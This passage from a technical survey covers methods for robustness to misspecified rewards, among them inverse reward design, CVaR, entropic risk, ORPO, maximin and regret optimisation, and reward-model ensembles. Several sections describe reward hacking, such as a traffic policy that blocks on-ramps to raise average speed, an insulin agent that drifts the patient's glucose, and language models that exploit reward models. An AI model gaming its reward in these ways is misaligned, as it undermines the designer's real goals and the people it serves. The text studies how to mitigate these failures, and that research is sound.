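Training methods often add a similar preference on purpose, as a bonus for randomness called entropy regularisation. With a bonus of strength τ, the robot chooses each route with probability proportional to exp(score/τ). Suppose τ = 1 and the designer scores the path at 6, the lawn at 4.61 and the road at −10. The robot then takes the path about 80% of the time and the lawn about 20%, the mixture she wants.

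This works only if she knows τ. If τ is actually 0.5, the robot crosses the lawn about 6% of the time and her largest regret is 3.76. If it is 2, the robot crosses a third of the time and her largest regret is 4. In this example, she does worse than with the path alone only if she misjudges τ by more than a factor of two. Xingcheng Xu proves that the bonus also removes the sudden jumps in behaviour, though it makes behaviour more random. In a larger problem, that randomness affects every decision, including those where she is sure what she wants.

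Developers who train language models on human feedback usually penalise departures from a reference policy instead. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the agent as maximising its reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far its choices differ from those of the reference policy. Each route's probability is then proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(score/β). If the reference policy already takes the path 80% of the time and the lawn 20%, a reward that scores the two equally leaves that mixture unchanged. The penalty selects the mixture the designer wants, but only because her reference policy already produced it.

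### Changing the reward over time

The designer can also do the mixing herself. Suppose she gives the robot the 0.55 reward for four deliveries and the 0.65 reward for the fifth. The robot takes the path four times and crosses the lawn once, without ever facing a tie. If losses add up across deliveries, her total regret is 16, or 3.2 per delivery, whichever utility she has. If the robot took the path every time, her total regret would be 20 if only speed matters.

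Zahavy and colleagues turn this into a general method. In each round, an algorithm adjusts the reward and the agent responds. The average of the resulting policies approaches the optimum, with an error roughly proportional to 1/√K after K rounds. The last policy may be far from optimal, so the designer has to keep all the policies and sample from them. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider this impractical for large models.

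Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead add to the state a record of how far the agent has fallen short of each requirement, and make the reward's weights depend on that record. When the patrolling agent has neglected one region for too long, that region's weight rises above 1 and the agent goes there. In a larger test with four regions, which required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs met every requirement. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) develops the same idea with a bounded, reshaped reward, whereas an earlier method used an infinite penalty for breaking a constraint.

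A designer who changes the reward in this way assumes that the agent optimises only for the current reward. If the robot anticipated the schedule and could delay a delivery until the reward was more favourable, she could not rely on one lawn crossing in five. She also needs the task to repeat. If the robot makes only one delivery, she can draw the reward at random, but then the 3.2 is only an average over her draw.

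### Accepting the best unrandomised policy

The remaining option requires the least of the agent. The designer chooses the best deterministic policy and writes a reward, such as the 0.55 reward for the path, that makes it the only optimal policy. She can always do this if she can write any reward. Skalse and Abate note that every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward, and she can choose the reward so that no other policy is optimal.

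With a short list of utilities, the designer can limit how much she gives up by weighting them equally. When she has two, a best response then minimizes the sum of its regrets under them. The 80/20 mixture has a regret of 3.2 under each, so a best response's regrets sum to at most 6.4, and neither can exceed that. At w = 0.5 the path and the road tie, with largest regrets of 4 and 6, so the limit holds however the robot breaks the tie. With k utilities, the same argument gives a limit of k times the minimax regret, which soon becomes too loose to be useful as k grows.

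*Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Mastin, Jaillet and Chin, 2014) studies such limits for problems like finding the shortest route. If each cost lies between a lower and an upper bound, the largest regret from planning with the midpoints is at most twice that of the best unrandomised choice, however many costs are uncertain. In the flower-bed example, the robot takes the footpath under the midpoint penalty of 1, and its largest regret is 0.5, compared with 0.375 for the best mixture. As with MDPs, finding the best unrandomised choice is usually NP-hard, even with a finite list of possible costs.

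Once the designer has found the policy, she could reward it directly, for example by giving the robot reward for each step on the gravel. She can then make the margin as large as she likes, but the reward is useless in a garden without a gravel path. The 0.55 weighting still applies there, but the new garden may have different routes, and some may tie at exactly that weight, so she would have to check her regret again.

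## Bayesian alternatives: treating the written reward as evidence

A reward that works in one environment can fail in another because the designer wrote it with only the first in mind. An agent can allow for this by treating the reward as evidence of her values rather than as a definition of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this inverse reward design (IRD). Their agent infers which true utilities would have led a fairly competent designer to write that reward for the environment she was considering. They compare this to how people interpret speech. If someone says that some of the apples are red, you assume that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

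### From a reward to a posterior

IRD describes each run of the agent by a list of features φ, such as the number of steps on grass and on dirt. A reward is a matching list of weights w, so a run scores w · φ. The method assumes that the designer is more likely to write a proxy if the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores well under her true utility:

P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β · w · φ̃)

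Here w is the vector of weights in a possible true utility, φ̃ is the vector of average features of an agent that follows the proxy in the training environment, and β measures how reliable the designer is. At β = 0 she writes proxies at random, and at very large β she always writes one of the best.

The agent inverts this with Bayes' rule to get its posterior, the probability of each possible utility once it has seen the proxy:

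P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior. The normalising constant Z(w) is the sum of exp(β · w · φ) over the behaviours of all the proxies she could have written.

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot can write three proxies, which send it across the lawn, along the gravel path or by the road, and she writes the one for the road. If only speed matters, the routes are worth 10, 6 and 4 to her, so with β = 0.5 she would make this choice with probability e²/(e⁵ + e³ + e²), or about 0.04. If the lawn matters too, the routes are worth 0, 6 and 8, and the probability is about 0.72. If the robot starts with even odds on these two cases, it becomes about 94% sure that the lawn matters. With β = 0.1 it would be only 64% sure.

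This calculation depends on the proxy only through the behaviour it produced in training. If the training garden had no flower bed, her proxy is equally likely under every possible penalty for crossing one. A weight of zero on flowers therefore doesn't change the robot's prior beliefs about the penalty.

Without the constant Z(w), adding 20 to every value of the speed utility would make that utility look far more probable, since any behaviour would then score highly under it. Dividing by Z(w) cancels the shift. But Z(w) is hard to compute because there are usually infinitely many possible proxies, each term in the sum requires solving a planning problem, and the agent needs a new total for every w it considers. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable.

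Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. In the first, the agent samples a finite set of proxies, finds the behaviour φᵢ that each produces, and adds the behaviour φ_w that is best for w itself:

Z(w) ≈ exp(β · w · φ_w) + Σ exp(β · w · φᵢ)

The method can compute the sampled behaviours once and reuse them, so each new w requires solving only one more planning problem, to find the best behaviour under w. Hadfield-Menell (2021) explains in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that adding this behaviour's term helps because it is the largest, and the largest term in a sum of exponentials often accounts for most of the total.

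The second approximation sums over possible runs ξ instead of over proxies:

Z(w) ≈ (Σ exp(w · φ(ξ)))^β

This is equivalent to applying inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, as if the designer had demonstrated the training behaviour β times. A larger β means the agent trusts the designer more.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD under four conditions in Lavaland, a grid world in which a robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass where possible and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while lava covered 5% of the test maps.

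| Condition | What the robot observes | How lava can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | Training gives no evidence about the weight on lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, each with readings for grass, dirt and target | The sensors agree in training, but lava looks like a target to one and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with a different distribution for each terrain | A linear reward fitted to the safe terrains gives lava an arbitrary value |
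| Classifier features | The output of a classifier that knows only the safe terrains | The classifier may label lava as a target |

The baseline was a literal agent that maximised the proxy. The other agents combined a cautious planner with an IRD posterior, each using one of the two approximations of Z(w). The experimenters measured the share of runs in which each agent touched lava.

In the first two conditions, the IRD agents entered lava less often than the literal agent. The paper plots the shares as bars without giving percentages, but in Hadfield-Menell's thesis the axis for these conditions runs only to 40%, so even the literal agent avoided lava in most runs, perhaps because there was so little of it. The pattern was much the same with raw observations, although the robot had no indicator for lava and the designer had forgotten that it might exist. The classifier condition, plotted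 on an axis that runs to 80%, was much harder for every agent. The literal agent was attracted to lava cells that the classifier mistook for targets, and the IRD agents had to reason about terrain labels that were already wrong.

### Where the caution comes from

The posterior alone would not have kept the robot out of the lava, because an agent that maximises expected reward acts as if the average of its candidate utilities were the true utility.

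Suppose the delivery robot has never seen a flower bed and thinks crossing one is equally likely to gain the designer 2 or lose her 2. The average is zero, which is also the value her proxy implies by leaving flowers out. The robot values the shortcut across the bed at 1 and the footpath at 0.5, so it crosses the bed, as a literal agent would.

To make use of the uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and choose the run with the best worst case:

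max over ξ of min over i of wᵢ · φ(ξ)

Now the shortcut counts as 1 − 2 = −1 and the robot takes the footpath. This is maximin over a sample, so the sample size affects how cautious the robot is. A utility with a posterior probability of 1% has about a 10% chance of appearing among ten samples, but a 99% chance among 500.

Like maximin, the rule also needs a common zero. If we measure every action's features relative to action B, B scores zero under all weights, and the robot picks B over A if A scores below B under even one sampled utility. If we measure from A instead, the same disagreement leads the robot to pick A. The problem is worse in approximate IRD, because shifting all the features by a constant leaves the posterior unchanged. The samples agree about differences between runs, but their absolute scores are not comparable.

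The planner therefore subtracts a reference value cᵢ from each sampled utility:

max over ξ of min over i of [wᵢ · φ(ξ) − cᵢ]

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three choices for the reference cᵢ: the value of the starting state, the value of the average features from training, and log Σ exp(wᵢ · φ(ξ)), which is close to the best attainable score when one run scores far above the others. If cᵢ were exactly the best score under wᵢ, the rule would be minimax regret over the sample. The training features worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training map, so the robot could usually find a route similar to one it had taken in training.

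Finding the worst weights separately for each step, instead of once for the whole run, had an even larger effect and made the robot avoid lava much more reliably. This step-by-step pessimism was a flaw in the tulips and roses example, but in Lavaland it made up for a limited sample, because a single set of weights no longer had to contain the worst case for every terrain at once.

This caution applies to anything unfamiliar. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. They suggest using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer.

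### More evidence from the designer

The designer can supply more evidence by writing a separate reward for each of several environments. If her errors are independent, the agent multiplies the likelihoods. In a study in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, 30 people tuned rewards for five grid worlds, either one world at a time or all five at once. Working on one world at a time was faster and gave lower regret in new worlds. Participants also rated it easier, at 5.49 against 2.35 on a seven-point scale. Applying IRD to the joint reward reduced its regret, but the regret was still higher than with separate rewards. A study with 60 people and a simulated robot arm had similar results. In both studies, participants saw the behaviour they were supposed to produce, so the experiments only tested how well people express a goal they already know.

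Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) point out in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that a finished reward shows only which behaviour the designer thinks best in training. In their example, Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her shopping agent correctly picks a $7 non-stop daytime flight, so she never discovers that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The active method gives her a choice between two rewards that ignore stopovers. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is what she wants, but by choosing the second she shows how much she dislikes flying overnight.

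The method picks the set of rewards whose answer should be most informative:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term favours questions whose answer the agent cannot predict. The second removes unpredictability that comes only from her unreliability, since an answer chosen by coin toss would be hard to predict but would teach the agent nothing. Unlike Regan and Boutilier's current-solution rule, this formula ignores whether the answer could change the policy.

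In tests with simulated designers, small sets of rewards chosen at random gave better results in new environments than ordinary IRD after as few as five questions. Choosing the sets by information gain did substantially better still. In another kind of question, the designer sets the weights of one or a few features while the rest stay fixed. Such questions each yield more information but take more computation, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) omitted them because of performance problems.

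These questions cannot reveal the weight of something that is absent from the training environment. The agent needs a different environment for that, and He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have it propose one. It selects the environment M for which the designer's next reward should reduce its uncertainty the most:

H(w | evidence so far) − expected H(w | evidence so far and her reward for M)

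They tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane around other vehicles and traffic cones. With a simulated designer, the method reduced regret faster than presenting environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. The environments it proposed often exposed failures of the current reward, including a crash on a nearly empty road, even though the formula does not directly select for failures.

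Fourteen robotics experts then designed rewards for the same task. The rewards they wrote with the method's proposals led to the fewest violations of seven criteria, such as colliding or leaving the road. In some of the proposed cases that experts rated worst, the car violated none of the seven criteria, for example when it narrowly missed another vehicle. A designer who searched only for violations would have overlooked these cases.

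When an expert notices a missing feature, she can add it, and the agent reinterprets all her earlier rewards with the longer feature list. This gives the designer a chance to discover an omission before deployment, but only if the simulator can generate an environment that reveals it. He and Dragan warn that the method works best when the simulated environments cover everything the robot will later meet. Searching them also takes a lot of computation. Each proposal compared 64 environments under 500 candidate rewards, or about 32,000 planning problems, and took four minutes even in this simple world.

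### Between the mean and the worst case

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object that planning for the worst case can produce a car that never merges onto a busy road. Their method, BROIL, uses conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average outcome in the worst part of a distribution. With α = 0.9, it averages the worst 10%. For a distribution of values X,

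CVaR_α(X) = max over σ of [σ − E(max(0, σ − X)) / (1 − α)]

BROIL then combines this with the mean, and the designer chooses λ between 0 and 1:

max over π of λ · E[V(π, w)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[V(π, w)]

At λ = 1 the agent maximises expected value, and at λ = 0 it considers only the bad tail. With sampled utilities and a known MDP, the problem is a linear program in the occupancy measure. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and to environments with unknown dynamics.

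In one test, a factory must decide when to replace machine parts. Leaving them alone is cheaper on average, but the chance of very expensive damage grows as a machine ages. The agent that maximised expected value never replaced any parts. At λ = 0, the agent always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. Intermediate values of λ greatly reduced the tail risk while lowering expected value only slightly.

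A second test gave the agent a demonstration that crossed only white cells, which left the penalty for red cells unclear. BROIL had better average and tail performance than both a maximin method and a method that does not account for risk. But Brown and colleagues measured performance across the agent's own posterior, so the test does not show what happens when the posterior is wrong. The reference point again affected the agent's behavior. At its most cautious setting, BROIL avoided red cells entirely when it measured value relative to the demonstrator, but took a shortcut through one when it measured absolute value, because the white cells might also carry a penalty.

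A more recent proposal concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which developers train a language model against a reward model fitted to people's preferences between answers. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the uncertain reward r for each answer with a single number, its entropic risk:

effective reward = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

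Here β sets how heavily an imaginary adversary is penalized for making low rewards more likely than the agent believes them to be. It does not measure the designer's reliability. When β is very large, the result is the mean reward, and as β approaches zero, it becomes the lowest reward the agent considers possible. Averaging several reward models and taking their lowest score, two common ways of combining them, are therefore the two extremes of one formula. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

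To compare these measures, suppose the delivery robot is nearly sure that crossing the flower bed loses the designer no utility, but assigns a small probability to a loss of 2. The footpath is certain to be worth 0.5.

| How the robot values the shortcut | 5% chance of a cost of 2 | 1% chance of a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0 | 0.80 |
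| Worst case | −1 | −1 |

Under CVaR or entropic risk, the robot takes the footpath when the chance is 5% and the shortcut when it is 1%. With λ above 0.56, BROIL's mixture would send it across in both cases. The worst case is the same in both columns, and the minimax-regret policy crosses a quarter of the time whether the chance is 5%, 1% or one in a million.

The bell-curve version can go wrong when the danger is rare and severe. With a 5% chance of danger and β = 0.5, it gives the shortcut a value of 0.71 instead of 0.35, so the robot would cross. Hahami and colleagues note that at very small β it errs in the other direction and can fall below the worst outcome the agent considers possible. Their paper, which is purely theoretical, also shows that a standard Bayesian derivation without the adversary reverses the signs and makes uncertain answers more attractive. So a designer who wants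 caution has to build it in, whichever posterior she uses.

### Can correct uncertainty prevent over-optimisation?

Some researchers argue that an agent with the right beliefs needs no extra caution. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has claimed that Bayesian uncertainty about the objective can overcome Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a reply to him, describes the proposal as replacing a single assumed objective with explicit uncertainty about which objective is correct.

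The simplest case for this view involves random errors. If a robot scores many routes with such errors, the highest score is probably too high. Suppose true values and errors both follow bell curves with the same spread. Then the true value of a route that scores 10 above average is, on average, only 5 above it. A Bayesian robot makes this correction for every route, so if its assumptions are right, its choice is no worse on average than it predicted.

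Correct beliefs can still lead to extreme behaviour. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, considers an agent that must pick one of several options, does not know which one carries the reward, and never sees the result. Given what it knows, the agent's best choice is to commit entirely to the most likely option, even though this may look like over-optimisation to an observer.

Whether an agent hedges depends partly on diminishing returns, which can lead it to hedge when maximising expected value, even without any added aversion to risk. Suppose a robot has a day to divide between deliveries and lawn care, and there is a 70% chance that the designer values only deliveries and a 30% chance that she values only the lawn. If each hour is worth as much as the last, the robot maximises expected value by spending the whole day on deliveries. If value instead grows with the square root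 of the time spent on the task she values, the robot spends about 84% of the day on deliveries and 16% on the lawn. If she turns out to value only the lawn, she still gets 39% of the value of a full day's lawn care.

*When Goodharting is optimal* also warns that an agent with many candidate rewards will focus on those that are easy to push to high values, as long as they are not too improbable. The post recommends putting the rewards on a common scale, which it says removes this problem completely, though every standard method introduces small distortions. The choice of scale can also determine which route the robot takes, as it did with the zero-one rule.

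*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* argues that Bayesian updating does not fully solve even the problem of lucky errors. In a comment on the post, a reader who defends some of Armstrong's suggestions agrees that his solution alone cannot fix either lucky errors or failures at extreme values. *AISC team report*, by participants in the AI Safety Camp research programme, concludes that maximising expected utility is always optimal for an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true utility, but that in some situations a badly chosen prior can greatly reduce what the agent achieves.

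I think that condition carries most of the argument's weight.

### When the prior or the model of the designer is wrong

The robot can recover from a badly wrong prior, provided it is not zero. Suppose the robot initially gives "the lawn matters too" a probability of only 1%. After the designer writes the reward that sends it by the road, the probability rises to 15%. If she independently does the same in two more gardens like this one, it reaches 98%. But if the probability starts at zero, it stays there whatever she writes, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood.

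The wet cement on the footpath is a case of this kind if none of the robot's candidate utilities penalizes walking on it. Hadfield-Menell's thesis models a robot that follows a person's orders, and shows that if the robot's picture of her preferences leaves out something she cares about, it keeps making mistakes indefinitely.

Such a robot also may not notice that anything is wrong. In one of Mindermann and colleagues' experiments, the true utility depended on interactions between features, but the agent considered only utilities that add features up. It became confident, but its regret in new environments was high. Both the risk measures and the choice of questions depend on the agent's uncertainty, so neither can help much when the agent is confident and mistaken.

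Minimax regret has the same blind spot. The two approaches differ more in how they treat utilities that are included but unlikely. If the designer widens her range for the flower-bed penalty from 0–2 to 0–10, the minimax-regret robot reduces its crossings from 25% to 5%. If a Bayesian robot instead moves 0.1% of its probability to a penalty of 10, the expected value of crossing falls by at most 0.01. A Bayesian can therefore include far-fetched utilities with little effect on expected values, which makes it easier to avoid a prior of exactly zero.

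Probabilities also make wrong answers less damaging. In the basic regret loop, a designer who misreads the first question about the flower bed permanently rules out the truth. If a Bayesian robot started from even odds and assumed she is right 90% of the time, the same mistake would lower the probability of the truth to 10%. If the robot repeated the question, one correct answer would restore even odds and a second would raise the probability to 90%.

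That recovery depends on her errors being independent. If she misunderstands the question in the same way each time, asking again only makes the robot more confident in the wrong answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer does not cover systematic errors, such as those the experts made in Booth and colleagues' study. A lower β would make the robot give less weight to such designers' written rewards, but the robot still could not correct for the likely direction of their errors.

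IRD also assumes that the designer has a definite true utility and is trying to serve it. Suppose she cannot decide between the two lawn utilities, so she writes the reward with a weight of 0.55 on speed, which sends the robot along the gravel path. The robot considers three possibilities: only speed matters, the lawn matters too, or her utility is an equal average of the two. With β = 0.5 and equal priors, it gives them probabilities of 15%, 35% and 50%, so it takes her indecision as evidence that she wants a compromise. This makes a cautious planner less cautious, because crossing the lawn is worth 5 under the average utility but 0 under one of the two she is considering. In Regan and Boutilier's method, the designer states her uncertainty directly, so the robot doesn't have to infer it from the reward.

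## Robustness around a proxy reward: worst-case value and worst-case regret

A designer may believe that her proxy reward is roughly right without knowing where it is wrong. She can define her uncertainty set as every reward close enough to the proxy, instead of listing other utilities she might have. She then has to decide what "close" means, and whether to maximize her worst-case value or minimize her worst-case regret.

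### Proxies that correlate with the true utility

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that designers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want over some familiar range of behaviour. In one of its test problems, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers, and the designer wants everyone's journeys to be short. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But a policy that maximises average speed makes its cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while the drivers on the ramps never arrive.

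Laidlaw and colleagues compare the proxy with the true utility under a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, whose occupancy measure is scaled to sum to 1. They standardise each reward by subtracting its average under the reference policy and dividing by its standard deviation there. The correlation ρ is the average product of the two standardised rewards over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They require only that ρ is positive, so the proxy can be badly wrong for states and actions that the reference policy rarely visits. They say that reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy has a lower true value than the reference policy.

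They then limit how far the new policy can move from the reference policy. They measure the distance between the two occupancy measures by the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_ref(s, a) − 1

This is 0 if the two policies behave identically. If the reference policy divides its time equally among three actions and the new policy always takes one of them, it is 2. If the new policy always takes an action that the reference policy takes 1% of the time, it is 99.

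Let m be the new policy's average standardised proxy reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that its true value, in standard deviations, exceeds that of the reference policy by at least

(1/ρ) · [m − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

So the agent should maximise its proxy value minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²). The penalty grows as the correlation ρ weakens. This training method is called occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO).

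Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the probabilities of actions instead, which can miss slow drift. In a simulation of a diabetic patient, the proxy counts the cost of insulin, so the agent learns to give slightly less at each step. Its choices stay close to the reference policy's, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost none of these penalties can guarantee an improvement. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because it takes only one action.

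In all five test problems, training on the proxy alone gave a lower true value than the reference policy, and training with the occupancy penalty gave a higher one. In the traffic problem, for example, the true value was −2,280 for the reference policy, −57,380 after training without the penalty, and −1,150 after training with it. But these figures use the penalty strength that gave the best true value, and a designer who cannot measure her true utility has no way to find that strength.

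### The worst reward with a given correlation

Liu and colleagues turn the same idea into a maximin problem. Their uncertainty set contains every reward that has correlation ρ with the proxy and a fixed average and standard deviation under the reference policy. The fixed values don't affect which policy is best, so we can use 0 and 1. If R₀ is the standardised proxy, every reward in the set has the form

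R = ρ · R₀ + √(1 − ρ²) · Z

where Z has average 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation with R₀ under the reference policy. The adversary can choose any such Z.

To find its worst choice, let L(s, a) = μ(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a), which tells us how many times more often the new policy visits a state and action than the reference policy does. We can split L − 1 into a part proportional to the proxy, m · R₀, and a remainder. The remainder consists of changes in behaviour that the proxy doesn't account for. The adversary makes Z low wherever the remainder is high. Since χ² is the average of (L − 1)² under the reference policy, the remainder has size √(χ² − m²), and the worst-case value is

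ρ · m − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − m²)

Liu and colleagues derive this formula using Lagrange multipliers, then train the policy to maximise it. The formula penalises the agent only for changes that the proxy doesn't explain, whereas ORPO penalises all changes.

Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy uses routes A, B and C equally often, and the proxy scores them 2, 1 and 0. If the true reward has a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy, only two standardised true rewards are possible.

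| Route | Standardised proxy | One possible reward | The other possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1.22 | 1.22 |
| C | −1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |

The reference policy averages 0 under both rewards. If the robot always takes A, as the proxy recommends, its worst-case value is also 0, so the designer has no guarantee of improvement. If it takes A two-thirds of the time and B the rest, it earns 0.41 under both rewards, which is the highest worst-case value possible. The ORPO penalty for the same correlation leads to a 70/30 mixture of A and B, whose worst-case value is 0.36.

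Liu and colleagues prove that if the true utility lies in the set, the worst-case formula gives a lower bound on the policy's improvement over the reference policy. The reference policy scores 0 on this formula, so an exact maximin policy does at least as well as the reference policy under every reward in the set.

### Where the reference policy never goes

There may also be a route D, through a pond, that the reference policy never takes. The correlation, average and standard deviation depend only on routes A, B and C, so the adversary can make the reward for D as low as it likes and stay within the set. The worst case then has no lower bound for a robot that takes D even once in a million deliveries. The theorem therefore covers only policies whose every action is one the reference policy sometimes takes.

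This robot would avoid D even if D were a bridge that saved an hour, just as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot would avoid a pot of gold as well as lava.

The agent has to learn where the reference policy doesn't go. Both methods estimate L by training a second neural network, called a discriminator, to tell the two policies' visits apart. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's original code trained this network too little. In the traffic problem, ORPO spent about 0.04% of its time in states and actions that the reference policy had not visited. This fell to about 0.02% with a better-trained discriminator, and the maximin policy spent no time there.

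In the tomato-watering gridworld, even the maximin policy spent 0.001% of its time in unvisited states. The reported worst-case values exclude those visits because the reward there has no lower limit. In the pandemic and insulin problems, the discriminator flagged no unvisited states for any policy, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have failed to detect them.

They also offer a version for a designer who knows which features matter but not how much. The reward is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights, and the adversary can change only the weights. Because a feature has the same weight everywhere, this also limits what reward the adversary can choose in unfamiliar places. The worst-case weights show the designer what her policy is most exposed to. In the traffic problem, almost all the worst-case weight for the general maximin policy fell on the distance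 between cars.

The extra protection from assuming known features depends on having the right ones. When the adversary could use only the proxy's features, the policy trained with known features had a worst-case value of 0.20 in the traffic problem and 0.65 in the pandemic problem. When the adversary could use the true utility's features instead, these values fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The policy trained without assuming any features hardly changed between the two tests, at about −0.06 for traffic and −1.11 for the pandemic. The policy trained with known features therefore still did better in the pandemic problem, but no longer in the traffic problem.

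### Results in five problems

The table compares ORPO with the general maximin method. In the language-model problem, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true utility. The worst-case columns use standardised rewards, on which the reference policy scores 0.

| Problem | True value, reference | True value, ORPO | True value, maximin | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, maximin |
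|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −0.028 | −0.002 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

In ordinary units, the worst cases for insulin are −27.5 for ORPO and −1.7 for maximin. The maximin policy had a better worst case than ORPO in every problem, although ORPO with a better-trained discriminator did best on the tomatoes, at −1.1. ORPO had higher true utility in three of the five problems. That comparison favours ORPO, because its settings were the ones with the best true value, while Liu and colleagues chose the maximin settings by worst-case value. The version with known features had true values of −675 on traffic and −9.9 on the pandemic, the only problems they ran it on.

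All the worst-case values in the table are below the reference policy's 0. An exact solution would have scored at least 0, so the training fell well short of solving the maximin problem. The maximin policies did improve on the reference policy under the true utility, but the theorem did not guarantee this for any of them.

The results also depend heavily on ρ, which the designer usually doesn't know. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. In the traffic problem, only the policies trained with 0.3 and 0.4 outperformed the reference policy, and in the pandemic and insulin problems only those trained with 0.7 and above did. In theory, setting ρ too low should only make the agent more cautious, and an exact maximin policy would still do at least as well as the reference policy. The poor results at low values therefore probably come from errors in training or in estimating L. Liu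 and colleagues suggest estimating ρ from a sample of states and actions for which someone can supply the true reward. They also propose choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the possible values of ρ, but they don't test this.

A penalty for leaving the reference policy can also fail because good behaviour may be as unfamiliar as bad behaviour. Suppose the reference policy has a proxy value of 0, a truly good policy has a proxy value of 4 at distance 2, and a policy that games the proxy has a proxy value of 10 at distance 4. The good policy beats the reference policy only if the penalty per unit of distance is less than 2, but it beats the gaming policy only if that penalty is more than 3, so no penalty strength makes the good policy score highest.

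*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested how often this happens in four small gridworlds, with ten training runs in each. With the ORPO penalty and one type of policy, a suitable penalty strength existed in every run in one world and in none of the runs in the other three. With another type of policy, it existed in 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of runs. The test ranks only three fixed policies, so ORPO might still find a useful compromise between them, as it did in Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato problem.

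Staying close to a reference policy at one stage of training may not help at the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models trained more conservatively on fixed data can exploit the reward more when they later train on their own new answers.

### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can also build the set by training several reward models and treating each as a candidate. The developer then trains the policy to maximise their average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Using the lowest score for each answer is more cautious than maximin over the list of models, because the lowest score can come from a different model for each answer.

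Hahami and colleagues derive these rules from a single formula for entropic risk. They explain that the lowest-score rule can do worse than the average when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike, because it uses only the minimum score. The disagreement penalty can also be unreliable, because an estimate of variance from five models has a relative error of about 71%.

No such rule can detect a mistake that all the models share, because disagreement reveals only errors specific to one model (*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, 2026). For example, if every model learned from annotators who liked long answers, they will all overrate padding. In Liu and colleagues' language-model problem, an ensemble raised the true value only from 15.97 to 16.12, a smaller gain than either ORPO or maximin produced.

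### Regret around a learned reward

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply minimax regret to language models. For a given prompt, number the possible answers from 1 to n. Let r̂ᵢ be the proxy reward for answer i and πᵢ the probability that the model gives it. The uncertainty set contains every list of rewards s whose total difference from the proxy is at most a budget δ:

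|s₁ − r̂₁| + … + |sₙ − r̂ₙ| ≤ δ

The "Wasserstein" in the title refers to a distance between probability distributions. Wang and colleagues start with distributions over reward functions, but a policy's expected reward depends only on the average reward for each answer, so the problem reduces to one over a simpler set of average rewards. They also prove that the problem can be solved one prompt at a time if the model is flexible enough to treat every prompt separately.

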